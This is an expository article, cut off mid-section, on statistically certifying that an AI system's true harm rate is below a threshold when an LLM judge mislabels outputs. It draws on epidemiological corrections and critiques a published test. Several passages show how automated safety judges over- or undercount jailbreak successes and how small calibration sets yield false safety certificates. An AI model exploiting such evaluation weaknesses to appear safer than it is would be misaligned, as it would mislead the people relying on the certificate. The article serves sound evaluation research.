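# Certifying that a true harm rate is below a threshold when the judge makes errors

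## What it means to certify a true rate

Certifying a harm rate means showing that an AI system produces harmful outputs less often than some chosen rate, with a stated limit on the chance of being wrong. People rarely have time to read every output, so evaluators leave most of the labelling to an automated judge, often a language model. The judge misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. Epidemiologists faced the same problem decades ago when they estimated how common a disease was from a test that is sometimes wrong, and much of the recent statistical work on language models as judges adapts their methods.

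Suppose a judge reads 10,000 outputs from a chatbot and flags 60 as harmful. The evaluator wants to claim that fewer than 1% of the chatbot's outputs are harmful. The flagged rate of 0.6% doesn't establish this by itself. The 10,000 outputs are a sample, and another sample could have given a somewhat different count. The judge can also make mistakes, so the evaluator doesn't yet know how many of the 60 flagged outputs are harmful, or how many of the other 9,940 are.

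The *true rate*, θ, is the share of outputs that are harmful in the population the claim is about, such as all replies to a stream of user requests or all replies to one fixed prompt. An output counts as harmful if human reviewers would label it so. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also take human labels as the truth in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assuming that the reviewers agree or have a fixed protocol for settling disputes. The *threshold*, τ, is the rate that the evaluator hopes to show θ is below, here 1%. The *flag rate*, p, is the share of outputs that the judge labels harmful, estimated here at 0.6%.

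Two probabilities describe the judge. The *true positive rate*, or sensitivity, s, is the probability that the judge flags a harmful output. The *false positive rate*, f, is the probability that it flags a harmless one. Their difference, s − f, is Youden's J, which equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags carry no information about harm.

To learn s and f, the evaluator needs some outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. These form the *calibration set*, with m1 harmful and m0 harmless outputs. The *evaluation set* contains the n outputs that only the judge has labelled, and is usually much larger.

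### Where the burden of proof lies

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the data overturn it, is that the system is not safe enough, meaning that its true harm rate θ is at or above the threshold τ. The evaluator certifies the system by rejecting that hypothesis in favour of θ < τ.

A Type-I error is issuing a certificate when the true rate θ is at or above the threshold τ, and a Type-II error is withholding one when θ is below τ. Feng and colleagues put the hard limit on Type-I error because it can send an unsafe model into use, whereas a Type-II error keeps a good one out of use. The evaluator sets this limit, the level α, in advance, typically at 5%. A *certificate* is then the statement that θ is below τ, made by a procedure whose probability of Type-I error is at most α.

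Starting from the assumption that θ ≥ τ matters most when there is little evidence. If a system instead passed unless the data proved it harmful, an evaluator could test ten outputs, find no harm and pass it. A system with a true rate of 5% produces ten harmless outputs in a row about 60% of the time, so the less an evaluator tested, the easier it would be to pass. When the starting assumption is θ ≥ τ, ten harmless outputs are not enough to certify a rate below 1%, but the lack of a certificate does not mean that the system has been found dangerous.

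Biologists have already debated this problem. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, complains that many researchers read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, although a conventional test can only provide evidence against its null hypothesis. A European guideline on pesticides, *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees*, therefore starts its higher-level field studies from the assumption that the product harms bees. For genetically modified crops, *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* calls the same reversal "proof of safety" and lists as its advantage that anyone who wants to demonstrate safety has to run experiments good enough to do so.

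### The bound when every label is right

Set the judge aside for a moment and suppose that people label all n outputs correctly. If the outputs are independent draws from the population, the number of harmful ones, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k or fewer is

P(X ≤ k; θ) = Σ C(n, i) θ^i (1 − θ)^(n − i), summed over i = 0, …, k.

For any k below n, this probability falls as θ rises, since a more harmful system is less likely to produce a low count. After counting k harms, the evaluator computes P(X ≤ k; τ), the probability that a system exactly at the threshold would produce a count that low, and certifies if it is at most α. Systems worse than τ are even less likely to produce such counts, so the limit on Type-I error holds for the whole null hypothesis. With n = 10,000, τ = 1% and α = 5%, the evaluator certifies on 83 or fewer harmful outputs. A system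 with a true rate of exactly 1% would be certified about 4.6% of the time.

The same calculation gives an upper confidence bound. Instead of testing one threshold, the evaluator can test every possible rate and keep those that the count fails to reject. Because the probability falls as θ rises, the surviving rates form an unbroken stretch from zero up to some value U, the solution of

P(X ≤ k; U) = α.

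This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) derives it in this way and shows that a spreadsheet can compute it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In one of Scholz's check examples, 12 events in 1,600 trials (0.75%) give a 95% upper bound of 1.21%.

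Since U is the point where the test switches from rejecting to not rejecting, rejecting θ ≥ τ at level α and finding U at or below τ are the same event. In the example, 83 harms give a bound just under 1% and 84 give one just over. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which concerns classifiers that may decline to answer, uses the identical rule: certification succeeds exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is no higher than the target. Drug regulators have worked with bounds of this kind too. In 2008 the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommended that before approval of a new diabetes drug the 95% confidence interval for its cardiovascular risk ratio should exclude 1.8 at the upper end. (A 2020 FDA draft was to replace that guidance.)

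With no harms at all the equation becomes simple enough to solve by hand. The probability of n harmless outputs in a row is (1 − U)^n, and setting it equal to α gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

At α = 5%, the natural logarithm of α is −2.996, so U is close to 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting a series of operations with no complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation for side effects that no trial participant had.

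For 520 outputs without a harm, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.57%. Bringing it below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean outputs, a figure that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alerts from a detector of AI-written text. If one output is harmful, the requirement rises to about 4,740. Even a system with a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 2,995 and failing certification, which is a Type II error. Counting alone is impractical for very low thresholds, since ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure rate takes about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

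The 5% is a limit on how often, over many repetitions, the procedure would certify a system whose true rate is above the threshold. It is not the probability that this particular system is above the threshold. The limit also depends on how the procedure is used. An evaluator who tests 299 outputs, finds a harm, and starts again with a fresh 299 until one batch has no harms will eventually certify almost any system, so *Two Conformal Constructions* requires the size of the audit to be fixed before anyone sees an outcome.

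### Guarantees at the actual sample size

Clopper–Pearson has a *finite-sample guarantee*, meaning that its limit on error holds for every n and every possible θ. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves a corresponding lower bound on the rate at which a group of AI agents succeeds, and the proof does not require n to be large. Many familiar error bars have a weaker guarantee, that their error approaches the stated level as n grows.

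For harms, the normal approximation and the exact method give very different upper bounds. The textbook bound from the normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate k/n. If k is zero, the standard error is zero and so is the bound, even after only five outputs. At n = 300 and τ = 1%, an evaluator using this formula would certify a system after observing zero harms or one, since one harm gives a bound of 0.88%. But a system with a true rate of exactly 1% produces at most one harm in 300 outputs about 20% of the time, so the Type-I error is about four times the nominal 5%. With the exact bound, the evaluator certifies only if there are no harms, and the Type-I error is 4.9%.

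In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that nominal 95% normal-approximation intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time in simulated evaluations with 100 questions. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide to recommend as a replacement, and prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that behaves much better than the textbook normal approximation.

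That seems right for reporting a benchmark score but is less convincing for a certificate. Their main simulations drew the true rate evenly from 0 to 1 and judged the intervals on average, whereas a certificate has to hold in the worst case, near zero, where safety thresholds lie. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound drops below 1% after 268 clean outputs, and a system with a true rate of exactly 1% produces 268 clean outputs 6.8% of the time, slightly more than the 5% limit the evaluator promised to keep. Scholz, who had accidents and defects in mind, chose the conservative bound for rare events and treated its extra width as a precaution. *CORE-RL* (2026) also uses the conservative bound, to certify control policies learned by trial and error.

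### What public test suites can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight widely used test suites against these limits, examining how often a system with a given harm rate would complete a whole suite without a harmful output. The table covers the five suites that Kaur discusses by name, with some entries calculated from the suite's size and the formulas above.

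| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after zero harms | Chance of zero harms at a true rate of 1% | Chance of zero harms at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12.2% |

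Certifying a rate below 1% requires 299 clean outputs, and seven of the eight suites are big enough. None is big enough for a threshold of 0.1%. A threshold of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean outputs, and for harms that rare Kaur advises looking for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

The suites are not really comparable. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the audit concerns what a suite of a given size could show. Kaur also distinguishes certifying one system from comparing two. Telling a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% one with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per system. AdvBench has only 22.6% power for that comparison, although a clean run on it bounds a single system's rate quite well.

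Kaur defends clean results against critics who think them worthless, and the table supports this defense at 1%. One of the supporting comparisons is weaker than it sounds. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts gives 1.4 times as much evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1% as a run with one harm does. But a system at 1% would produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so a run with only one is also evidence for the lower rate.

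All these figures assume independent outputs, but benchmarks often contain families of prompts written from a shared template. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur estimates that 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. It matters just as much which population the rate describes. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four prompts out of 328 on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. As a rate per prompt, that gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the rate per response, which is closer to what users meet, can't be calculated from the published count. Finding no harmful outputs on test prompts also puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator can defend an assumption linking the two.

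The harm rate in Kaur's theorems is also the rate "under that rule", meaning whatever scoring rule is in use, and Kaur notes that a stricter judge makes it higher. If the scorer is an imperfect judge, the theorems therefore bound p. The same is true of the Clopper–Pearson bounds that Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* on the probability that a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully. They let a classifier, a word blacklist or a human moderator decide what counts as harmful and treat those decisions as an oracle's, an assumption they describe as standard. The mathematics is sound, but the bounds apply to θ only if those decisions are always correct.

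### From flags to harms

How p relates to θ takes one line to derive. A share θ of the outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction s of those. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

p = sθ + f(1 − θ),

or, rearranged, p = f + Jθ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Lee and colleagues both start from this identity, though for them the "positive" label is a correct answer. As Fiedler puts it, the raw count estimates p and not θ, and the two agree in general only for a perfect judge.

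Suppose first that the judge behind the 60 flags is lenient, with s = 40% and f = 0.1%, and that 125 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful. The judge catches 50 of the 125 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 9,875 harmless outputs, for a total of about 60 flags. The true rate is then 1.25%, so the sentence the evaluator wanted to write is false.

Suppose instead that the judge has s = 90% and f = 0.5%, and that only 11 outputs are harmful. It catches about 10 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the rest, so the total is again about 60. The true rate is now 0.11%, less than a fifth of the flag rate. A judge with f = 0.6% would flag about 60 outputs even from a system that produced no harmful ones.

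The raw rate is too low when missed harms outnumber false alarms, and too high when they are fewer. The two balance at θ = f / (1 − s + f), which is about 0.17% for the lenient judge and 4.8% for the jumpy one. Harmless outputs are usually far more numerous than harmful ones, so when harms are rare, false alarms often outnumber missed harms and the raw rate overstates the true rate. Relying on this overstatement works if the balance point is at or above τ, as it is for the jumpy judge, though some systems that deserve a certificate will be refused. It fails badly with the lenient judge, and the evaluator cannot tell which judge they have without knowing s and f.

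Real judges err in both directions on the same material. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares automated evaluators with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under a jailbreak attack called GCG. The human labels mark 48 responses (4.6%) as successful attacks. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, misses 3 of these and wrongly flags 20 others, for a total of 65 (6.3%). The HarmBench classifier misses 21 and wrongly flags 6, for a total of 33 (3.2%). Treating those 33 flags as true labels gives an exact 95% upper bound of about 4.2%, which is below the 4.6% rate from the human labels on the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified samples, finds large overcounts of attack success and reports that judges do only slightly better than chance on average.

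Judging more outputs does not help, because the error bars shrink around the flag rate p rather than the true rate. With the lenient judge and 10,000 outputs, the exact bound computed from 60 flags is 0.74%. With a million outputs and the same flag rate, the bound falls to 0.61%, but the true rate is still 1.25%. An evaluator who applies the 5% test to the raw flags would issue the false certificate more than 99% of the time with 10,000 outputs, and would be almost certain to issue it with a million.

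In statistical terms, the flags alone leave θ *unidentified*, because even unlimited flags would determine p exactly but still be compatible with many true rates. The evaluator also needs s and f, which have to come from human labels. With these, and a judge with J above zero, the evaluator can correct for the judge's errors. But s and f are estimates, often from a few dozen harmful examples, so the certificate also has to account for their uncertainty.

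## Testing the true rate with a corrected threshold

Suppose for now that the evaluator knows s and f exactly. The flag rate is p = f + (s − f)θ, so if s is larger than f, p rises in a straight line as θ rises. A system exactly at the threshold, with θ = τ, has a flag rate of

τ′ = f + (s − f)τ.

It follows that θ is at or above τ if and only if p is at or above τ′. The evaluator can't observe θ without human labels, but can test p against τ′ using the flags alone. Feng and colleagues base their whole procedure on replacing τ with τ′.

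The corrected threshold τ′ can be higher or lower than the original threshold τ. With τ = 1%, τ′ is 0.50% for the lenient judge from the previous section, which catches 40% of harms and flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. If this judge flags 60 of 10,000 outputs, the flag rate of 0.6% is above τ′, so the evaluator withholds the certificate. For the jumpy judge, which catches 90% of harms and flags 0.5% of harmless outputs, τ′ is 1.40%. The evaluator could then certify with up to about 120 flags in 10,000 outputs, so 60 flags would easily pass.

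The evaluator needs no approximation so far, because the number of flags is binomial with rate p. The exact binomial test still applies with τ′ in place of τ, and it keeps its finite-sample guarantee. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, credits Reiczigel and colleagues with developing the first exact confidence intervals of this kind in 2010.

Feng and colleagues' test assumes that s is larger than f, and so does everything below. If s were smaller, the inequality would reverse, and a low flag rate would be evidence of a high harm rate.

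### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Solving the same equation for θ gives an estimate of the true rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ − f) / (s − f),

where p̂ is the observed flag rate. The physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The numerator removes the false alarms that the judge would raise if every output were harmless. Dividing by s − f then scales the remainder up to allow for missed harms. Applied to the 60 flags, the formula recovers the true rates of the earlier examples, 1.25% with the lenient judge and 0.11% with the jumpy one. The estimate is below τ exactly when p̂ is below τ′, so both formulas make the same comparison.

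Nobody knows s and f exactly, though. The evaluator has to replace them with ŝ, the share of the m1 harmful calibration outputs that the judge flagged, and f̂, the share of the m0 harmless ones that it flagged. Rogan and Gladen also worked out what this does to the variance of θ̂, which becomes

[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + θ̂² ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m1 + (1 − θ̂)² f̂(1 − f̂)/m0 ] / (ŝ − f̂)².

With s and f known, only the first term would remain.

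The extra terms can be much larger than the first. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. An earlier validation study of the same test, on 221 infected and 32 uninfected women, found one false positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the sample of 32 uninfected women, and testing more people in the survey would not reduce that part. An evaluator could not certify a rate below 5% from these data, even though the estimate is less than half that.

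The estimate can also be negative, when the observed flag rate is lower than f̂. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, got an estimate below 0 or above 1 in 4% of their simulated data sets. They also mention an Australian survey of a stomach bacterium in which the correction would have given two age groups a negative infection rate. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, but Flor and colleagues warn that such estimates may mean the measured error rates don't fit the new data, in which case it may be better not to correct.

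This warning deserves more weight in certification than it has in epidemiology. An f̂ that is too high can produce a negative estimate, which looks like the best possible evidence of safety. It also raises τ′, which makes a certificate easier to get. Overestimating s raises τ′ too. Underestimating either rate only makes the evaluator more cautious.

### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

Adding 1.645 standard errors to θ̂, using the 1978 variance, gives an unreliable upper confidence bound. Flor and colleagues simulated 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes, with 1,000 data sets for each, and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true prevalence. The Rogan–Gladen interval's coverage was well below 95%. So was the Clopper–Pearson interval's when they corrected it with ŝ and f̂ as if these were the true values, because an exact method for p does not account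 for errors in the estimates of s and f.

Lang and Reiczigel proposed a better interval in 2014. According to Hársfalvi, they objected that treating estimated error rates as known makes intervals far too optimistic when the validation samples are small or moderate. Their remedy adapts a familiar trick for binomial proportions, adding a few imaginary successes and failures before computing anything. If the judge flagged h of the m1 harmful calibration outputs, g of the m0 harmless ones and k of the n evaluation outputs, the adjusted rates are

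s̃ = (h + 1)/(m1 + 2), f̃ = (g + 1)/(m0 + 2), p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²),

where z is the normal quantile, 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. These go into the Rogan–Gladen formula to give θ̃, and into the variance, with m1 + 2, m0 + 2 and n + z² as the sample sizes. The interval extends z standard errors either side of θ̃, after a small shift of the centre by

2z² [ θ̃ s̃(1 − s̃)/(m1 + 2) − (1 − θ̃) f̃(1 − f̃)/(m0 + 2) ].

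Even if the judge makes no errors on the calibration set, s̃ is now below 1 and f̃ is above 0, so the calibration variance is never zero. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the upper end of the interval computed with z = 1.645.

Lee and colleagues recommend this interval for language-model judges. In their simulations, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 outputs for evaluation and 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones for calibration. They ran 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1, and the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at each. The interval for the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate. They then estimated how often people prefer each of six chatbots to its rivals on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth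 of the human votes for calibration, coverage ranged from 95% to 99%.

Those results support using the interval to report a score, but they are much weaker evidence for using it to certify a rate below 1%. The Chatbot Arena intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and Flor and colleagues drew their true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and always used at least 50 positive validation samples. A two-sided interval can also reach 95% coverage while missing more often on one side than the other, and a miss can produce a false certificate only when the interval's upper end is below the true rate.

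### The test with estimated error rates

Feng and colleagues work on the scale of the flags. Their test takes four steps.

1. Run the judge on the human-labelled calibration set and compute ŝ and f̂.
2. Form the estimated threshold τ̂′ = f̂ + (ŝ − f̂)τ.
3. Lower it by a safety margin, to get the critical flag rate

   c = τ̂′ − z √[ τ̂′(1 − τ̂′)/n + τ² ŝ(1 − ŝ)/m1 + (1 − τ)² f̂(1 − f̂)/m0 ],

   where z is 1.645 for α = 5%.
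4. Run the judge on the n evaluation outputs and certify if the observed flag rate p̂ is below c.

The first term under the root measures how much the flag rate of a system exactly at the threshold would vary from one sample of n outputs to another. Because judging is cheap, the evaluator can usually make this term as small as they like by increasing n.

The second term covers the uncertainty in s. It has a factor of τ² because only a share τ of the outputs would be harmful at the threshold, so an error in ŝ moves τ̂′ by τ times as much. This uncertainty can matter even when τ is 1%, because the harms that the judge catches add only sτ to the flag rate. As a fraction of sτ, the standard error from this term is √[(1 − s)/(s·m1)], which doesn't depend on τ. With s = 90% and 50 harmful calibration outputs, it is about 5%.

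The third term covers the uncertainty in the false positive rate, f, and its weight, (1 − τ)², is close to 1. When harms are rare, even a small error in the estimate of f applies to nearly every output, so this term is usually the largest.

These are the three terms of the 1978 variance, apart from the division by ŝ − f̂, but Feng and colleagues compute them for a system exactly at the threshold, with τ and τ̂′ in place of θ̂ and p̂. This is sensible for a test, because a false certificate is easiest to obtain at the threshold and the margin should be correct there.

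If the evaluator tries several judges on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, ŝ and f̂ will make that judge seem more accurate than it is. Feng and colleagues therefore call for choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the number of judges tried.

### A worked example

Suppose that τ = 1% and α = 5%, and that the judge flags 45 of 50 harmful calibration outputs and 5 of 1,000 harmless ones. Then ŝ = 90%, f̂ = 0.5% and τ̂′ = 1.395%. With n = 10,000, the three variance terms are, in millionths, 1.38 for the evaluation sample, 0.18 for s and 4.88 for f. The square root of their sum is 0.254%, so the margin is 0.417% and the critical flag rate is 0.978%. The evaluator certifies on 97 flags or fewer, compared with about 120 if s and f were known. The judge flagged 60, so the evaluator issues the certificate. The Lang–Reiczigel method gives an upper bound of 0.49%,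 which is also below τ.

If the calibration set has only 200 harmless outputs, with one false alarm among them, the estimates ŝ, f̂ and τ̂′ are the same, but the term for f is five times as large. The critical flag rate drops to 0.557%, or 55 flags, and the evaluator has to withhold the certificate. Judging a million more outputs would barely help, because over 90% of the variance comes from the calibration set.

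Feng and colleagues draw the calibration set at random from the same population as the evaluation set, so at a true rate of 1% the evaluator would have to label about 5,000 outputs by hand to find 50 harmful ones. Labeling a few hundred would turn up only a handful of harmful outputs.

### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 5.1, that conditional on the human-labelled calibration set the Type-I error of this test is at most

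α + O( 1/√n + 1/√m1 + 1/√m0 ).

The O stands for "some constant times", and the theorem does not give the constant. The proof treats the flag rate and the two estimated error rates as approximately normal. It bounds the error from this approximation with the Berry–Esseen inequality, a standard result on how far the distribution of an average can be from normal.

Feng and colleagues' theorem establishes that the Type-I error approaches α, or something lower, as all three samples grow. This is weaker than the "finite-sample Type-I error control" claimed in their abstract, and weaker than their statement in the discussion of the theorem that the error is strictly controlled at α. The inequality holds at every sample size, but it limits the error only to α plus an unknown amount, so an evaluator who has promised an error of at most 5% can't use it to show that the promise is kept. Even if the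 constant in that amount were 1, a calibration set with 25 harmful outputs would add 20 percentage points to the limit, and reducing the addition to one point would take 10,000 harmful outputs.

The words "conditional on the calibration set" mean that the outputs and their human labels are fixed, and so are m1 and m0, but the proof still averages over the labels the judge might have given those outputs. The bound therefore describes the procedure before the judge has run. Once the judge has been lucky on the calibration set, the chance of a false certificate can be close to 100%.

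Feng and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They list the normal approximations as a limitation, because these "may lose precision" when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small, for example fewer than five outputs. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future remedy. If "fewer than five" refers to the whole calibration set, I think it is far too low a threshold for concern, because the number that matters is m1.

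### Five harmful examples

Suppose a judge catches 70% of harms and never raises a false alarm, and a system's true rate is exactly 5%, equal to τ. Certifying this system would be a Type-I error. Suppose also that n is 10,000 and the calibration set contains five harmful outputs, about as many as 100 random outputs from this system would include.

The judge catches all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. When that happens, ŝ is 100%, so the variance term for s, which contains ŝ(1 − ŝ), is zero. The term for f is also zero because f̂ is zero. The calculation is then the same as for a perfect judge with no uncertainty about its error rates. The estimated threshold is 5% and the critical flag rate is 4.64%. The real flag rate is 70% of 5%, or 3.5%, which is more than six standard errors below the critical rate, so a false certificate is practically certain. If the judge misses one or more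 of the five, the critical rate falls to 2.5% or lower and the evaluator withholds the certificate. The Type-I error is therefore about 17% instead of the promised 5%.

A better judge makes this worse because it is more likely to make no errors on a small calibration set. The table gives the test's Type-I error for two judges that raise no false alarms, again with τ = θ = 5% and n = 10,000.

| Harmful outputs in the calibration set | Type-I error, s = 70% | Type-I error, s = 90% |
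|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 45% |
| 10 | 12% | 26% |
| 25 | 7% | 10% |

The test is still unreliable when the 100 calibration outputs are drawn at random and the number of harmful ones varies. For the judge with s = 70%, there is a 21% chance that the set contains at least one harmful output and the judge catches every one, and nearly all of those cases end in a false certificate.

This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, which allows an error of that size when m1 is five. Epidemiologists faced a related problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when infections were rare and test error rates were uncertain. In an abstract on Stanford Health Care's website, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) warn that large-sample approximations and the conventional bootstrap may both be invalid in such cases.

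The Lang–Reiczigel bound works better with the five examples. When the judge catches all five, s̃ is 6/7, and with enough harmless calibration outputs to estimate f precisely, the upper bound is typically about 5.6%, too high for a certificate. But the imaginary success and failure pull s̃ towards one half, which is cautious only if s is above one half. A judge with s = 40% catches four or five of the five harmful outputs 8.7% of the time, and the upper bound then usually falls below 5%. The error rate is about 8.5%, which is better than 17% but still over the limit. A guarantee at these sample sizes requires bounds that hold for every possible s and f, which the next section constructs.

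Feng and colleagues also try restricting ŝ and f̂ to ranges that the evaluator already believes contain the true rates, mainly so that the test certifies more safe systems. An upper limit on s would prevent the perfect score in the example. A lower limit is riskier. If the evaluator assumes that s is at least 80% when it is really 70%, every estimate of s is too high and, as Feng and colleagues warn, the test may certify unsafe systems. The tightest ranges in their experiments lie within 1% to 5% of the judge's true rates, and an evaluator is unlikely to know those rates so precisely.

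### The experiments

Feng and colleagues report that the Type-I error stayed under control at 5% in the simulations and on three public data sets. They estimated each error probability from 1,000 trials, drawing new calibration and evaluation sets for each trial.

The synthetic experiments use a threshold of 25%, 100 calibration outputs and 10,000 evaluation outputs, with true rates from 1% to 50%. In one series, the judge catches 95% of failures while its false positive rate rises from 5% to at least 70%. The test keeps its Type-I error below 5% even with the worst of these judges, though it certifies fewer good systems. This is a success for the variance correction, since such a judge's raw flags would give a badly wrong failure rate.

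Two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, were tested as classifiers on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and Hate Speech Offensive, a collection of tweets. A failure was a wrong classification, so θ was their error rate. Larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether each classification was right. On Jigsaw the judging used two prompts, and an output was flagged only if both verdicts were that the classifier had erred. The third data set, SafeRLHF, is closest to the problem of certifying a harm rate. It contains replies from Alpaca-7B with human labels for safety, and the judges decided whether each reply was unsafe.

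The experiments on these data sets don't really cover the low rates that matter for safety, even though the threshold τ ranged from 1% to 99%. The model and the data fixed the true rate θ, which was 41% for Qwen on the tweets, and it is easy to avoid certifying a 41% failure rate as below 1%. Type-I error is hardest to control when θ equals τ, which for that model happens only at 41%. In the synthetic runs it happens at 25%, where 100 calibration outputs include about 25 failures. At a true rate of 1%, 100 outputs would include one failure on average, and 37% of the time they would include none, leaving ŝ undefined.

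Small calibration sets can give inaccurate estimates even at high failure rates. In a separate check on Jigsaw, Feng and colleagues varied the calibration set from 25 to 100 outputs and found that ŝ and f̂ were right on average, with a spread that shrank as one over the square root of the set's size. Individual estimates can still be far off, as in some of the four cases they picked from the tweets to show how their test and a test on human labels alone can disagree. All four cases use the same classifier and judge, with 25 calibration tweets each, but their estimated false positive rates are 0%, 8%, 16% and 53%.

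That last case ends in a false certificate. The true failure rate is 41%, above the 30% threshold, but the inflated f̂ raises τ̂′ to 67%, far above the observed flag rate of 44.7%. The reported standard error of 12.6 percentage points fits an evaluation set of only 25 tweets, although no count out of 25 gives a rate of 44.7%. With a larger evaluation set, the standard error would be smaller and the test would give the false certificate by a wider margin.

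## Upper bounds that hold at any sample size

The normal-approximation test can issue far too many false certificates when the calibration set contains few harmful outputs. Clopper–Pearson bounds guarantee their error limit at any sample size, and they apply here because each of the three unknown rates has its own binomial count: k of n for p, h of m1 for s, and g of m0 for f. An evaluator can compute an exact bound for each rate and combine the bounds by arithmetic.

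### A bound from two counts

The simplest combination ignores the false positive rate altogether. The evaluator computes an upper bound p_U on the flag rate and a lower bound s_L on the true positive rate, each with an error probability of α/2. The upper bound on the true rate is then

θ ≤ p_U / s_L.

The proof takes three lines.

1. Whatever f is, p = sθ + f(1 − θ) ≥ sθ, so θ ≤ p/s.
2. The bound p_U is too low with probability at most α/2, and s_L is too high with probability at most α/2, so the probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most α.
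3. Whenever both are right, θ ≤ p/s ≤ p_U/s_L.

Line 2 is the union bound, which medical statisticians usually call the Bonferroni inequality. *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates in Published Results* uses it for the difference between two published estimates, combining the endpoints of two 97.5% intervals into one 95% interval. The inequality doesn't require the two counts to be independent, so it would still hold if the calibration outputs were also part of the evaluation set.

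Suppose again that the judge flags 60 of 10,000 outputs and catches 45 of 50 known harms, with τ = 1% and α = 5%. The 97.5% upper bound on the flag rate is 0.772%, and the 97.5% lower bound on s is 78.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the harm rate, so the evaluator can certify, but a 61st flag would push the bound past 1%. If the judge had instead caught 18 of 20 known harms, which is also 90%, s_L would be 68.3% and the bound on the harm rate would be 1.13%, so the evaluator could not certify.

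This calculation uses no outputs labeled harmless, and the proof does not assume that s is larger than f. If a judge flagged outputs at random, s would equal p, and p_U/s_L would exceed 1 unless one of the two bounds had failed. If the judge catches none of the known harms, or the calibration set contains none, s_L is zero and there is no certificate. The proof does assume that the judge catches the system's own harms at the same rate as the known ones, which a later section examines.

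The evaluator may also split α unevenly if they choose the split before seeing the counts. With a million outputs and 6,000 flags, giving 0.5% to the flag rate and 4.5% to s lowers the bound only from 0.79% to 0.78%.

The two-part bound avoids the previous section's false certificate at τ = 5%, which arose when a judge with s = 70% caught all five harmful calibration outputs. When every trial succeeds, Scholz's closed form for the lower bound on s applies, and here it gives 0.025^(1/5), or 47.8%. The judge flags about 350 of the 10,000 outputs, so p_U is about 3.9% and the two-part bound is about 8.1%. Because this is above 5%, the evaluator withholds the certificate.

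The bound can be too low by chance. A judge with s = 40% catches all five harms only 1% of the time, but when it does, the bound is typically about 4.8% and the evaluator issues a false certificate. If the judge catches four of the five, the bound is about 8%.

### Subtracting the false alarms

The two-part bound counts every flag as a caught harm, so if the judge's false positive rate is 2%, no amount of judging could bring the bound below 2%.

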